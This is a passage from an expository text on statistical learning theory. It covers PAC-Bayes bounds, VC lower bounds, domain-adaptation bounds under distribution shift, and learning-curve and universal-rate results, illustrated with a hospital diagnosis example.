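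This formula also gives a smaller margin when many classifiers are near-copies of one another. Suppose P spreads its weight evenly over a million classifiers, and 1,000 of them do equally well on the sample. If Q is spread evenly over those 1,000, KL is log 1,000, or 6.9, compared with log 1,000,000, or 13.8, if Q puts all its weight on one of them. With λ set for each case, spreading Q reduces the margin at n = 10,000 from 0.029 to 0.022. If all million classifiers are copies, Q can equal P, so KL is zero and the margin is 0.012, the same as the one-sided margin for a single classifier. The guarantee covers only the average classifier drawn from Q, and a particular draw may be worse.

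Chaining and PAC-Bayes both improve on the plain union bound, and one can combine them. Audibert and Bousquet (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Generic Chaining*, observed that generic chaining, a refinement of chaining due to Xavier Fernique and Michel Talagrand, already uses measures that can serve as priors over classifiers. *Combining PAC-Bayesian and Generic Chaining Bounds* (Audibert and Bousquet, 2007) calls generic chaining the optimal union bound and combines it with PAC-Bayes in a single inequality that also accounts for variance.

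### The worst distribution

No refinement can improve the VC rate for every distribution at once. The standard proof, outlined in the University at Buffalo notes, is to construct a bad distribution, pick the true labelling at random and show that no method can have a small expected error.

For the case without noise, take d points that the class shatters. Give d−1 of them probability 1/n each, put the remaining probability on the last point, and label every point by a fair coin toss. Each rare point has about a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, and a method can only guess the label of an absent point. Any method therefore has an expected error of at least about 0.18(d−1)/n, which matches the rate of the bound for zero training error, apart from the logarithm.

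With noisy labels the rate is $\sqrt{d/n}$. In the lower-bound construction, all d points are equally likely, and at each point one label is slightly more common than the other, by a margin γ. Which label is more common has to be learned from the sample. Each point occurs about n/d times, and detecting a margin of γ takes about $1/\gamma^2$ observations. If γ is close to $\sqrt{d/n}$, any method will pick the less common label at a fixed fraction of the points, and its excess risk will be of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$. Because γ shrinks as n grows, the construction uses a different distribution for each sample size, which is allowed in a uniform lower bound.

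Although the rates match, the numerical values differ. If the labels at the d points are fair coin tosses, every classifier has a risk of 50%, and the classifier that predicts the majority training label at each point has a training error about $0.4\sqrt{d/n}$ lower. For d = 11 and n = 10,000 this gap is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 14 to 28 in the table. Other distributions may have larger gaps, but some of the difference must come from logarithms and loose constants in the proofs.

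People who call the VC bound loose usually mean that the gap on a particular distribution shrinks faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, or is far smaller from the start. This is consistent with the lower bound, because real patients need not resemble d equally common cases with nearly random labels. To prove a better rate for the hospital, we have to use some fact about its patients or its learning method beyond the value of d.

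## Finite-sample proofs for a shifted target

If the new patients come from another hospital, the shift part of the gap, $R_T(h)-R_S(h)$, is no longer zero. The bounds on $R_S(h)$ still hold, but the training hospital also needs a bound on how much worse its classifier does at the target hospital. We assume it has X-rays from the target hospital but no diagnoses for them.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

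Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known bound for this situation in 2007, and *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) revised it. The proof compares the trained classifier h with h*, the classifier in the class with the lowest sum of source and target risk, but doesn't require anyone to find h*. That lowest sum is λ, which is unrelated to the λ in the PAC-Bayes bound. $R_S(h,h')$ and $R_T(h,h')$ are the probabilities that two classifiers h and h' disagree on a source input and on a target input.

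If h misdiagnoses a target patient, then either h* also misdiagnoses that patient or the two classifiers disagree. If they disagree on a source patient, one of them is wrong. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}R_T(h)&\le R_T(h^*)+R_T(h,h^*)\\&\le R_T(h^*)+R_S(h,h^*)+D\\&\le R_T(h^*)+R_S(h^*)+R_S(h)+D\;=\;R_S(h)+D+\lambda,\end{aligned}$$

where D is the largest change in disagreement between the hospitals for any pair in the class:

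$$D=\sup_{h,h'}\big|R_T(h,h')-R_S(h,h')\big|.$$

Bounding $R_S(h)$ with the VC bound gives, with probability at least 1−δ, for every h in the class,

$$R_T(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac4n\Big(d\log\frac{2en}{d}+\log\frac4\delta\Big)}+D+\lambda.$$

The proof doesn't assume covariate shift. If the relation between X-ray and disease changes a lot, no classifier does well at both hospitals, and λ is large.

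D has to compare how often pairs of classifiers disagree at the two hospitals. The 2007 version compared only how often each single classifier gives a positive diagnosis, which is not enough. Suppose half the X-rays at each hospital show a shadow, half carry a metal marker, and the patients with a shadow are exactly the ones who are ill. At the source, the marker appears exactly when the shadow does, while at the target the two are independent. The class contains two classifiers, one that predicts illness from the shadow and one that predicts it from the marker. Both give a positive diagnosis to half the patients at each hospital, so the 2007 divergence is zero. The shadow classifier is always right, so λ is zero too. But the marker classifier makes no errors at the source and is wrong for half the target patients. The two classifiers never disagree at the source and disagree on half the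 target patients, so D is 0.5, and $R_S(h)+D+\lambda$ equals the marker classifier's target error.

| Term | Available without target labels? | As n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical source risk | Yes | Approaches the source risk of the returned classifier |
| Sampling term | Yes | Vanishes |
| D | In principle, from unlabelled inputs | Stays the same |
| λ | No | Stays the same |

D and λ therefore remain in the bound even with infinite source data. The λ term remains even when the two hospitals are identical. If the best classifier errs on 10% of patients at both, λ is 20% and the bound for that classifier is 30%, three times its actual error. Feng and Tian (2024) point out this factor of three in closely related bounds in *Lecture 2* of a short course on transfer learning.

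A modest number of target labels can be more useful than any amount of source data. Ben-David and colleagues consider a class with d = 1,601, for which D, λ and an allowance for estimating D add up to 0.715. The bound for training only on m labelled target examples has a sampling term of about $\sqrt{d/m}$, which falls to 0.715 at about 3,130 examples. Beyond that number, their bound is lowest when the hospital ignores its source data.

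### Estimating the divergence

The hospital can estimate a divergence by training a classifier to tell source X-rays from target X-rays. If the best such classifier has an error rate of e on equal numbers of both, the divergence is 1−2e. To estimate D, the hospital searches over classifiers of the form "h and h′ disagree on this input".

The estimate needs a lot of data. With m unlabelled X-rays from each hospital, the 2010 bound adds

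$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For d = 11, m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, this term is 0.60, although the proof needs only half of it. Reducing the full term to 0.05 takes about 2.2 million X-rays from each hospital.

D is also hard to compute, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is intractable in general. A classifier that separates the hospitals less well than the best one gives too low a value for D. Breitholtz and Johansson note that for neural networks such approximations give lower bounds on the divergence, whereas a guarantee requires an upper bound.

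Still, D is easier to estimate than total variation, which is the largest difference in probability over all sets of inputs, including sets that no classifier in the class can pick out. No one can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it equals 1 whenever two hospitals have no image in common.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended D to other losses. Their discrepancy distance replaces the probability that two models disagree with the expected loss between their outputs:

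$$\mathrm{disc}=\sup_{h,h'}\big|\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(h(x),h'(x))]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell(h(x),h'(x))]\big|.$$

For the 0-or-1 loss, the discrepancy is D. The same proof works for any loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, such as absolute error. For example, if the models are h(x) = ax with a between −1 and 1, the discrepancy for absolute error depends only on the hospitals' averages of |x| and equals twice the difference between them.

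Other distances lead to the same additive form. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The paper's bound on the excess target loss of ordinary training grows linearly with this distance, and it gives an example where slower growth is impossible.

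### Multiplying instead of adding

Under covariate shift with overlap, a hospital that knows the density ratio w can avoid both D and λ, because

$$R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

A proof can weight each source example by w, the ratio of target to source density, and bound the difference between this weighted average loss and the target risk. More source data then shrinks the whole error term. But if losses lie between 0 and 1, a single weighted loss can be as large as β, the maximum of w, so the margins from Hoeffding's inequality and Rademacher complexity both become β times as wide.

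Suppose patients over eighty make up 2% of the source and 22% of the target, and nothing else differs. Then w is 11 for them and about 0.80 for everyone else, so β is 11. For linear classifiers on ten measurements with n = 10,000, the smallest of the margins calculated earlier was 0.14. Without shift, a training error of 12% would guarantee a risk below 26%, which is loose but might be tolerable. With shift, the margin is multiplied by 11 to give 1.54, so the bound is vacuous, as it would be for any original margin above 0.091. To get back to 0.14, the hospital would need at least 121 times as many examples, because the margin shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

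Much of this looseness comes from allowing every weight to be as large as 11, when only 2% of source patients have that weight. The average of $w^2$ over the source is only 3.04. For one classifier fixed in advance, with n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the one-sided Hoeffding margin is 1.2 percentage points without weights and 13.5 with them. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the average of $w^2$ to bound the variance, gives a weighted margin of 4.4 points. Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, describe a 2010 result by Corinna Cortes, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri that bounds the target error if this average is finite, even when w has no maximum.

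Of 25 bounds that Breitholtz and Johansson list, 22 add the measure of shift to the sampling term and three multiply the two. Most of the 25 contain a quantity like λ that requires target labels, or a divergence that is intractable for neural networks. They found only three that avoid both problems under covariate shift and overlap, and two of those are multiplicative.

Importance weighting also requires w, which a hospital can't always learn from samples. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that the required sample sizes can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how source and target relate.

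A simple construction shows how this can happen. Suppose there are a trillion possible images, all equally likely at the source, and half of them show pneumonia, but the hospital doesn't know which half. At the target, either only the images with pneumonia occur or only the ones without. Then β is only 2, and a classifier that gives everyone the same diagnosis is perfect at the target. If the hospital knew w, it could work out from its labelled images which diagnosis that is. But with 100,000 labelled source images and 100,000 unlabelled target images, the chance that any image appears in both samples is only about 1%, and without a match the hospital can only guess.

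### A divergence of 1

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) gives an example in which the divergence is at its maximum but the target is easy. In a medical version, both hospitals measure one quantity, and patients are ill if its true value is above 0. Source readings are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The target's scanner adds an unknown constant c to every reading. For each possible c, the class contains a classifier that uses a threshold of 0 for the source scanner and c for the target scanner.

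Suppose the target readings run from 2 to 4. D is 1, because the classifiers for c = 0 and c = 5 agree on every source patient and disagree on every target patient. λ is 0, because the classifier with the right c is perfect at both hospitals. The bound on target error for a classifier with no source errors is therefore 100%. But if the hospital knows that patients' true values have the same distribution at both hospitals, it can use the midpoint of enough unlabelled target readings to estimate that c is 3, and then diagnose essentially every target patient correctly.

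If the hospital doesn't know how the true values are spread, the bound's pessimism is justified. The hospital would also see readings from 2 to 4 if c were 0 and every patient were ill, or if c were 5 and every patient were healthy. Any prediction for a target patient is wrong in one of these two cases, so every method errs on at least half the patients in at least one of them. The bound has no term for knowledge of the spread, so it is the same whether or not the hospital has that knowledge.

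The divergence can also be near 1 in real problems where a classifier is still useful on the target. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it distinguished NIH images from Mount Sinai images almost perfectly. If a class contains that network and a classifier that always gives the same answer, D is at least 0.999, so the bound on the error rate is at least 99.9%. But the pneumonia classifier from Mount Sinai did much better than guessing on NIH images.

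Ben-David and colleagues found something similar in 2007 when they trained a program to label words by part of speech in financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. The estimated divergence was 1.796 on their scale from 0 to 2, but the program mislabelled only 25.3% of the words. A random projection of the input onto 200 dimensions cut the divergence to 0.223 but raised the error to 56.1%, because it also removed information the program needed. A projection designed to keep that information gave a divergence of 0.211 and an error of 21.6%. So a low divergence helps only if the source error stays low too.

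The bound seems more useful for comparing choices of training data than for its numerical value. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as sources. For books and DVDs, the estimated divergence alone was well above one half, so the bound gave no useful guarantee. But sources with a larger divergence led to larger target errors, and the mix of source and target data that minimised an approximation to the bound also gave a low error in practice.

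### Impossibility without further assumptions

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a bound cannot, in general, drop D or λ. They consider three assumptions: the inputs are distributed similarly at source and target, some classifier in the class does well on both, and the shift is covariate shift. If either of the first two fails, the other two together don't guarantee success for any method without target labels.

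In the scanner example, if we count the scanner as part of the input, the rule linking inputs to disease is the same at both hospitals, so this is covariate shift. One classifier is perfect at both hospitals, but because their inputs are not similar, no method can guarantee an error below 50%.

The need for a small λ is less obvious, but a variant of Feng and Tian's example with interleaved points shows it. Each patient has a whole number from 1 to 200. The source has only odd numbers and the target only even ones, all equally likely, and the class consists of thresholds. Two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, which contains almost equally many odd and even ones, so D is just 0.01, although total variation is 1. Every source patient is healthy. The target patients may all be healthy or all be ill, and the hospital sees the same data in both cases, so any method errs on at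 least half the target patients in one of them. λ is 0 if the target patients are all healthy but 0.99 if they are all ill, because a threshold that is then right about one group is wrong about nearly all of the other.

Feng and Tian state the general result that, for any learning method and any small ε, there is a problem with covariate shift and D at most ε on which, with probability at least one half, the method misclassifies at least half the target patients. The same holds if the source risk of the best target classifier is small instead of D.

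Importance weighting does not overcome this limitation. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues show that reweighting the source data can greatly improve the classifier in one problem and make it much worse in another, even when a hospital can't tell the two problems apart using its data.

### Transfer exponents

These theorems concern the worst problem that fits the assumptions. D has a similar worst case built in, because it takes the largest change over every pair of classifiers, including pairs that no sensible method would return. Samory Kpotufe and Guillaume Martinet introduced a different measure, the transfer exponent, in 2018. Their version depends only on how the inputs are distributed at source and target. In 2019 Steve Hanneke and Kpotufe gave a version for hypothesis classes, which also depends on where the true decision boundary lies. Write $\mathcal{E}_S(h)$ and $\mathcal{E}_T(h)$ for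 the excess risk of h on source and target. In the 2019 version, a number ρ > 0 is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C,

$$\mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho}\le C\,\mathcal{E}_S(h)\quad\text{for every }h\text{ in the class.}$$

In an example that Feng and Tian adapt from Hanneke and Kpotufe, the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 at the source and from 0 to 1 at the target, and the classifiers are thresholds. The true threshold is 0.5, and D is also 0.5. Setting the threshold 0.02 too high produces a source error of 1% and a target error of 2%. In general, the target error is at most twice the source error, so ρ is 1 and C is 2. If a classifier errs on 1% of source patients, this limits its target error to 2%, while the bound with D limits it only to 51%. More data reduces the source error and therefore the target error.

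Unlike D, the exponent depends on the direction of transfer. Suppose the true threshold is 1.5 and the two hospitals swap roles. The source now has nobody above 1, so every threshold above 1 makes no errors there, but it may misclassify a quarter of target patients. No finite exponent works, although D is still 0.5.

Transfer exponents can also help where importance weighting fails. Suppose the target inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the source inputs have density 2x, which thins out towards 0. The density ratio 1/(2x) is unbounded, and the average of its square is infinite. If the true threshold is 0, a classifier with threshold t has a target error of t and a source error of $t^2$. The exponent is 2, and a source error of 1% means a target error of 10%. If the true threshold is 0.5, the exponent is only 1, because the source has plenty of inputs near the threshold and its shortage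 near 0 hardly matters.

Zhou and Yang give a rate, based on Kpotufe and Martinet's work, for classification problems with more flexible boundaries and the same pair of input distributions. When the underlying curve has a bounded slope, n source examples are roughly as useful as $n^{3/4}$ target examples, up to a constant, so a million source examples would be about as useful as 32,000 target examples.

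However, ρ depends on the true boundary, so a hospital without target labels can't calculate it, just as it can't calculate λ. The exponent can also be too coarse. Dong and colleagues point out that it is infinite in the scanner example, and it doesn't distinguish between two other problems they give. In both, the target covers the interval from −1 to 1, which contains the true threshold. The source has no data between −1 and 1 in the first problem, and none between −0.5 and 0.5 in the second. Averaged over possible thresholds, the lowest achievable target error is 25% in the first and about 6% in the second, but the exponent for the hardest case is infinite in both.

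### Methods that may decline

Another response is to let the method refuse. In a setting that Adam Klivans and colleagues defined in 2024, the method looks at labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and then either returns a model with a guarantee or rejects the target. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, give the first efficient methods of this kind for neural networks that predict a number. If the method accepts, then with probability at least 1−δ the model's root-mean-square error on the target is at most

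$$\min_f L_S(f)+\min_{f'}\big[L_S(f')+L_T(f')\big]+\varepsilon,$$

where L is the root-mean-square error and the second term is the version of λ for this loss. There is no divergence term. In its place, one of their methods builds a set of features from both samples, checks on fresh data whether these features vary together in the same way at both hospitals, and rejects if they don't.

The result makes no assumption about the target inputs, but the source inputs must not have too many extreme values. The method is guaranteed to accept, with probability at least 1−δ, only when the two input distributions are identical, so it may reject a hospital where the model would have worked well.

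If the source hospital never treated children and 10% of target patients are children, we would rather abstain on the children and predict for the other 90% than reject the whole target hospital. In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced a setting in which a method can abstain on individual inputs. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) give a method for this setting in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*. The method first trains a classifier on the source. It then looks for a region, described by a polynomial, that contains a far larger share of the target data than of the source data. It rejects every input in that region and repeats the search until no such region is left.

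Split λ into the source risk $\lambda_S$ and the target risk $\lambda_T$ of the best joint classifier. If the method may reject at most a fraction η of source patients, the share of target patients that it both accepts and misdiagnoses is at most

$$\lambda_T+\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\lambda_S+\min_f R_S(f)\Big)+\varepsilon,$$

again with probability at least 1−δ. If $\lambda_S$, $\lambda_T$ and the lowest source risk are all 1% and η is 10%, this is 21% plus ε. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues found simple examples in which either the error or the rejection rate must be of the order of $\sqrt{\lambda_S}$. The efficient versions also need source inputs from a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a normal distribution or uniformly random binary strings, which X-rays don't follow.

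The guarantee limits rejections only at the source, so the method may reject every target patient. That would be sensible in the scanner example, where the two hospitals have no inputs in common. The patients with odd and even numbers are a harder case, because a method that uses thresholds can barely tell the two hospitals apart. It could well accept the target and diagnose everyone as healthy. If every target patient is ill, the guarantee still holds because λ is 0.99, but the hospital has no way of knowing λ's value.

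## Learning curves for a single distribution

When a hospital's new patients again come from the same distribution as its training patients, only the sampling part of the gap remains. No method can improve on the VC rate for every distribution at once, but the hospital has only one distribution, and its error may fall much faster than that rate.

### The upper envelope

Take the noise-free example behind the earlier lower bound, with d = 11. It has ten rare kinds of patient and one common kind, but each rare kind now has a fixed probability p instead of 1/n. A method that remembers the diagnosis of every kind it has seen and tosses a coin for the rest has an expected error of about

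$$5p(1-p)^n.$$

For any fixed p, the error falls exponentially with n. If p is 0.001, the error is 0.18% at n = 1,000 and 0.00002% at n = 10,000. A bound that holds for every distribution must hold for every p, and the worst p changes with n. The worst p is 1/(n+1), or about 0.001 at n = 1,000 and 0.0001 at n = 10,000. Substituting this value gives an error of about 1.8/n, which is the upper envelope of all the curves. Each curve touches the envelope near a single sample size and then falls below it. At n = 10,000, the envelope is about 800 times as high as the curve for p = 0.001.

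Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, studies a more general version of this calculation. In the simplest case, a learner masters each situation the first time it occurs. If situation k has probability $p_k$, the probability that the next situation is unmastered after n trials is $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n$. With K equally likely situations, this is the exponential curve $(1-1/K)^n$. If $p_k$ falls off like $k^{-(1+a)}$, the curve is a power law, $n^{-a/(1+a)}$. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and only secondarily on the learner. This conclusion may be too strong for classifiers, because the model leaves out generalisation from one situation to another.

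### The experiments of Cohn and Tesauro

Around 1990, Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, measured learning curves for two similar tasks with 50 inputs. In the first task, the inputs were zeros and ones, and the correct answer was "yes" if more than half were ones. In the second, they were numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer was "yes" if they added up to more than 25. The networks had no hidden units, so they were linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 51 in both tasks. For each training set size, from 40 to 500 examples, Cohn and Tesauro trained twenty networks and tested them on 2,048 fresh examples.

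The error fell exponentially with binary inputs, and a 1/n curve fitted poorly. With real-valued inputs, a 1/n curve fitted very well (r² of 0.996, against 0.943 for an exponential), and the error was within a small constant factor of a theoretical bound based on the VC dimension. Two harder tasks, which needed a hidden layer, showed the same difference between binary and real-valued inputs, though the evidence for an exponential was weaker. So the VC dimension alone can't predict the shape of a learning curve, but the worst case is sometimes close to the error on an ordinary problem.

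### Grouping classifiers by their true error

In 1994, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues showed in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* how to use knowledge of the distribution in a union bound. In the simplest version, the class has K classifiers, one of them is perfect, and the learning method returns any classifier that makes no training errors. A classifier with true error ε makes no errors on n examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$.

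The ordinary union bound treats all K classifiers as if their error were exactly ε, so the chance that any classifier with a larger error survives is at most $K(1-\epsilon)^n$. Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, the returned classifier has an error of at most

$$\frac{\log K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Haussler and colleagues instead group the classifiers by their true error. If $Q_j$ classifiers have error $\epsilon_j$, and we number the groups from the lowest error to the highest, the chance that any classifier with error $\epsilon_i$ or more survives is at most

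$$\sum_{j\ge i}Q_j(1-\epsilon_j)^n.$$

A group with a high error therefore contributes little to the sum unless it has an enormous number of members.

Suppose the class has $2^{100}$ classifiers, one of which is perfect on this hospital's patients while the others each err on at least 20% of them. The expected number of imperfect classifiers that classify all $n$ training examples correctly is then at most $2^{100}\times0.8^n$.

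| n | Ordinary bound on the error, at 95% confidence | Expected number of wrong survivors, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36% | 53 billion |
| 311 | 23% | 0.9 |
| 325 | 22% | 0.04 |
| 400 | 18% | 0.000000002 |
| 1,000 | 7% | about $10^{-67}$ |

The expected number of imperfect classifiers that fit all n training examples falls below one at n = 311. At n = 325, there is at least a 95% probability that only the perfect classifier fits all the examples. The ordinary bound still allows an error of 7% at n = 1,000.

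The ordinary bound is loose because it ignores the distribution. Both calculations use the union bound, so that doesn't explain the difference. The ordinary bound allows for a classifier with an error of 5%, say, although no such classifier exists for these patients. If the hospital knew that zero was the only possible error below 20%, the ordinary bound would be almost enough by itself, because it falls below 20% at n = 362.

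The union bound may add further looseness when classifiers are nearly identical. If all the wrong classifiers in the example were copies of one with a 20% error rate, 14 examples would be enough to eliminate them with 95% probability.

### Sudden drops in error

The example has a gap, because no classifier has an error between 0 and 20%. Some physicists had predicted that such a gap would produce exponential learning curves. But Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, found no evidence of a gap in the tasks where they saw exponential curves. Error can also drop suddenly without a gap, if few enough classifiers have errors near zero.

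To see this, consider classes with N parameters and samples of size n = αN, and let N grow while α stays fixed. This is the proportional limit, which physicists call the thermodynamic limit. Let s(ε) be an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of classifiers with error ε, divided by N. Each group then adds at most

$$\exp\big(N\,[\,s(\epsilon)+\alpha\log(1-\epsilon)\,]\big)$$

to the sum. For large N this is negligible if s(ε) is less than −α log(1−ε). The bound on the error is therefore the largest ε at which s(ε) is still at least as large as −α log(1−ε). Haussler and colleagues call s(ε) the entropy and −log(1−ε) the energy, after the corresponding quantities in statistical mechanics. As α grows, the energy term rises, and the largest crossing point can either slide towards zero or jump.

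Consider linear classifiers whose N weights are each +1 or −1 (Ising perceptrons), with inputs that have no preferred direction. A classifier with j weights that differ from the true ones has error $\frac1\pi\arccos(1-2j/N)$, and there are $\binom Nj$ such classifiers. As the number of training examples per weight, α, increases, the bound on the error falls gradually to about 26% and then jumps to zero at α = 1.448.

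For 1,000 weights, adding up the groups directly shows that about 1,460 examples are enough at 95% confidence, while the ordinary bound requires about 34,000. The ordinary bound is so much larger because it treats all $2^{1000}$ classifiers as if they were as hard to eliminate as one with a single wrong weight, which has an error of only 2%. Only 1,000 classifiers have a single wrong weight. The grouped bound is probably still somewhat loose, since a non-rigorous calculation from physics puts the true jump at α = 1.245 for a method that picks a survivor at random.

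The curve also depends on the correct labels, even when the rules and inputs are the same. Suppose each example has 1,000 independent yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Each rule in the class has a list of inputs and answers "yes" if every input on the list is "yes". If the correct answer is always "yes", each example rules out about half of the inputs that could still be on the correct rule's list, and 15 examples are enough to leave only the correct rule with 95% probability. The ordinary bound requires 1,005 examples. But if the correct answer is always "no", which the class also allows, the bound of Haussler and colleagues falls only gradually.

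Noise can also remove the jump. In a version of the perceptron problem where no classifier in the class is perfect, the jump disappears from the bound once the lowest possible error exceeds about 1.2%.

The main difficulty with the method is that the size of each group depends on the distribution and the correct labels, which a hospital doesn't know. Haussler and colleagues call their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive", and they worked out their examples only for finite classes. Kowalczyk and Ferra, in *MLP Can Provably Generalize Much Better than VC-bounds Indicate*, extended a related method to networks with hidden layers, for inputs that lie close to a particular kind of curve. They count the patterns of right and wrong answers that the class can produce on the sample, rather than classifiers. If the correct answer is the same for every input, their bound on the error in the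 proportional limit is about 20% with ten examples per first-layer connection, while the VC bound is still 100%.

### Three universal rates

For noise-free data, Bousquet and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial classes, there are only three possibilities for the universal rate: the error falls exponentially, it falls like 1/n, or no rate holds for every distribution.

Any finite class has an exponential learning rate. If ε is the smallest nonzero error in a class of K classifiers, the probability that at least one classifier with nonzero error correctly labels all n training examples is at most $K(1-\epsilon)^n$.

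The error in learning a threshold on the real line falls at a rate of 1/n. Suppose patients are ill if a reading is above an unknown value, and readings are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A hospital that sets its threshold midway between the highest healthy reading and the lowest ill one in a sample of n patients has an expected error of about 1/(2n). For any method, there is some distribution on which the error falls no faster than 1/n.

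If the readings and thresholds are whole numbers from 1 upwards, the rate is exponential, although the VC dimension is 1 in both cases. The rates differ because only the class of real-valued thresholds has an infinite Littlestone tree. This is an endless branching series of inputs in which each input depends on the labels so far, and for every finite sequence of labels, some classifier in the class fits it. With real-valued thresholds, there is always another reading between the highest healthy one and the lowest ill one, so the branching can continue forever. With whole numbers, one ill patient with a reading of 50 leaves at most 50 possible thresholds, so the branching after that label must eventually stop.

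The class of all functions has no guaranteed rate, and Novikov's formula helps explain why. If the frequencies of the situations fall off like $k^{-1.1}$, the error falls like $n^{-0.09}$, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes about 100 billion times as many examples. For some other distributions, the error falls even more slowly. Bousquet and colleagues show that a class has no guaranteed rate when it has an infinite tree of a second kind, in which each step presents a larger set of inputs than the last and the class can still label that set in every possible way.

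These three rates depend little on the VC dimension. Suppose the inputs fall into separate groups of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each classifier answers "yes" to some members of one group and "no" to everything else. The VC dimension is infinite, so no uniform guarantee is possible. But the first example labelled "yes" identifies the group, which leaves finitely many classifiers, so the universal rate is exponential.

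For other classes, fixing the distribution hardly helps. Bousquet and colleagues cite a proof by András Antos and Gábor Lugosi that, for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d for which every learning method has some distribution where its error is at least about d/(2n) for infinitely many sample sizes n.

### Empirical risk minimisation and noisy labels

In the uniform theory, a hospital can learn any learnable class by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns whichever classifier makes the fewest training errors. Universal rates depend more on the method. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) proves that, on noise-free data, the error of the worst ERM method converges to zero at one of four rates, if it converges to zero at all. For noisy labels, Hanneke and Moran found the best possible rates, and *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*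 (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) gives the rates of ERM.

| Class | Best method, no noise | Empirical risk minimisation, no noise | Best method, noisy labels | Empirical risk minimisation, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite class | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ |
| Whole-number thresholds | $e^{-n}$ | $1/n$ | $e^{-o(n)}$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ |
| "Yes" to exactly one whole number | $e^{-n}$ | $\log(n)/n$ | $e^{-o(n)}$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ |
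| Linear classifiers on two measurements | $1/n$ | $\log(n)/n$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ |
| "Yes" to at least half of one group, for groups of 2, 4, 8, … | $e^{-n}$ | arbitrarily slow | $e^{-o(n)}$ | arbitrarily slow or worse |

Empirical risk minimisation can lose the exponential rate when it learns a whole-number threshold for diagnosing illness. If nobody is ill, it may set the threshold just above the highest reading it has seen. For some distributions, about 1/n of patients have higher readings, and the method misdiagnoses them all. A better method diagnoses nobody until it sees an ill patient, then uses the lowest reading from an ill patient as its threshold.

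The extra logarithm in the third row comes from the number of examples needed to see every kind of patient. Suppose there are K equally common kinds and nobody is ill. Seeing all K kinds takes about K log K examples, and until then the method may return a classifier that wrongly diagnoses an unseen kind as ill. With 10,000 examples, a kind can still be missing when K is about 1,400. The error is then 0.07%, about seven times 1/n.

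With noisy labels, the rates describe excess risk. Suppose a finite class has K classifiers and the best one's error is at least γ lower than any other's. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that another classifier does at least as well on the sample is at most $Ke^{-n\gamma^2/2}$, which still decays exponentially in n. The entry $e^{-o(n)}$ means that any rate slightly slower than exponential, such as $e^{-n/\log n}$, is achievable. The entry $o(n^{-1/2})$ means that on each distribution the excess risk eventually becomes much smaller than the uniform rate of $1/\sqrt n$, but how much faster it falls depends on the distribution.

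### Unknown constants

A rate with unknown constants doesn't determine the error at a given n. For a million classifiers with noisy labels, the bound $Ke^{-n\gamma^2/2}$ guarantees selecting the best classifier with 95% probability after about 3,400 examples if γ is 0.1, but only after about 336,000 if γ is 0.01, and the hospital doesn't know γ.

The constants can also be too extreme for a theorem to explain an observed curve. There are finitely many linear classifiers on 50 binary inputs, so the theorem for finite classes guarantees an exponential rate in the first task of Cohn and Tesauro. But a linear classifier can differ from the correct rule on just one of the $2^{50}$ possible input vectors, which makes ε about $10^{-15}$ and the bound $K(1-\epsilon)^n$ vacuous until n exceeds $10^{15}$. The experiment showed an exponential curve with at most 500 examples, so something else must explain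 it.

For a rich enough class, no sample size is sufficient for every distribution. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) proves this for a family of flexible classifiers on inputs from 0 to 1. For any sample size n, the proof divides the interval into 2n equal parts, each with its own label. For any learning method, some choice of labels and frequencies leads to an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The error can still go to zero on every fixed distribution as n grows.

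Extrapolating from the start of a learning curve can mislead, because the curve may later change shape. In the two harder tasks of Cohn and Tesauro, the curves visibly did so at about 200 examples. Novikov adds that different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. A hospital that needs a guarantee at its actual n can use a uniform bound if d is finite, or test the finished classifier on new patients.

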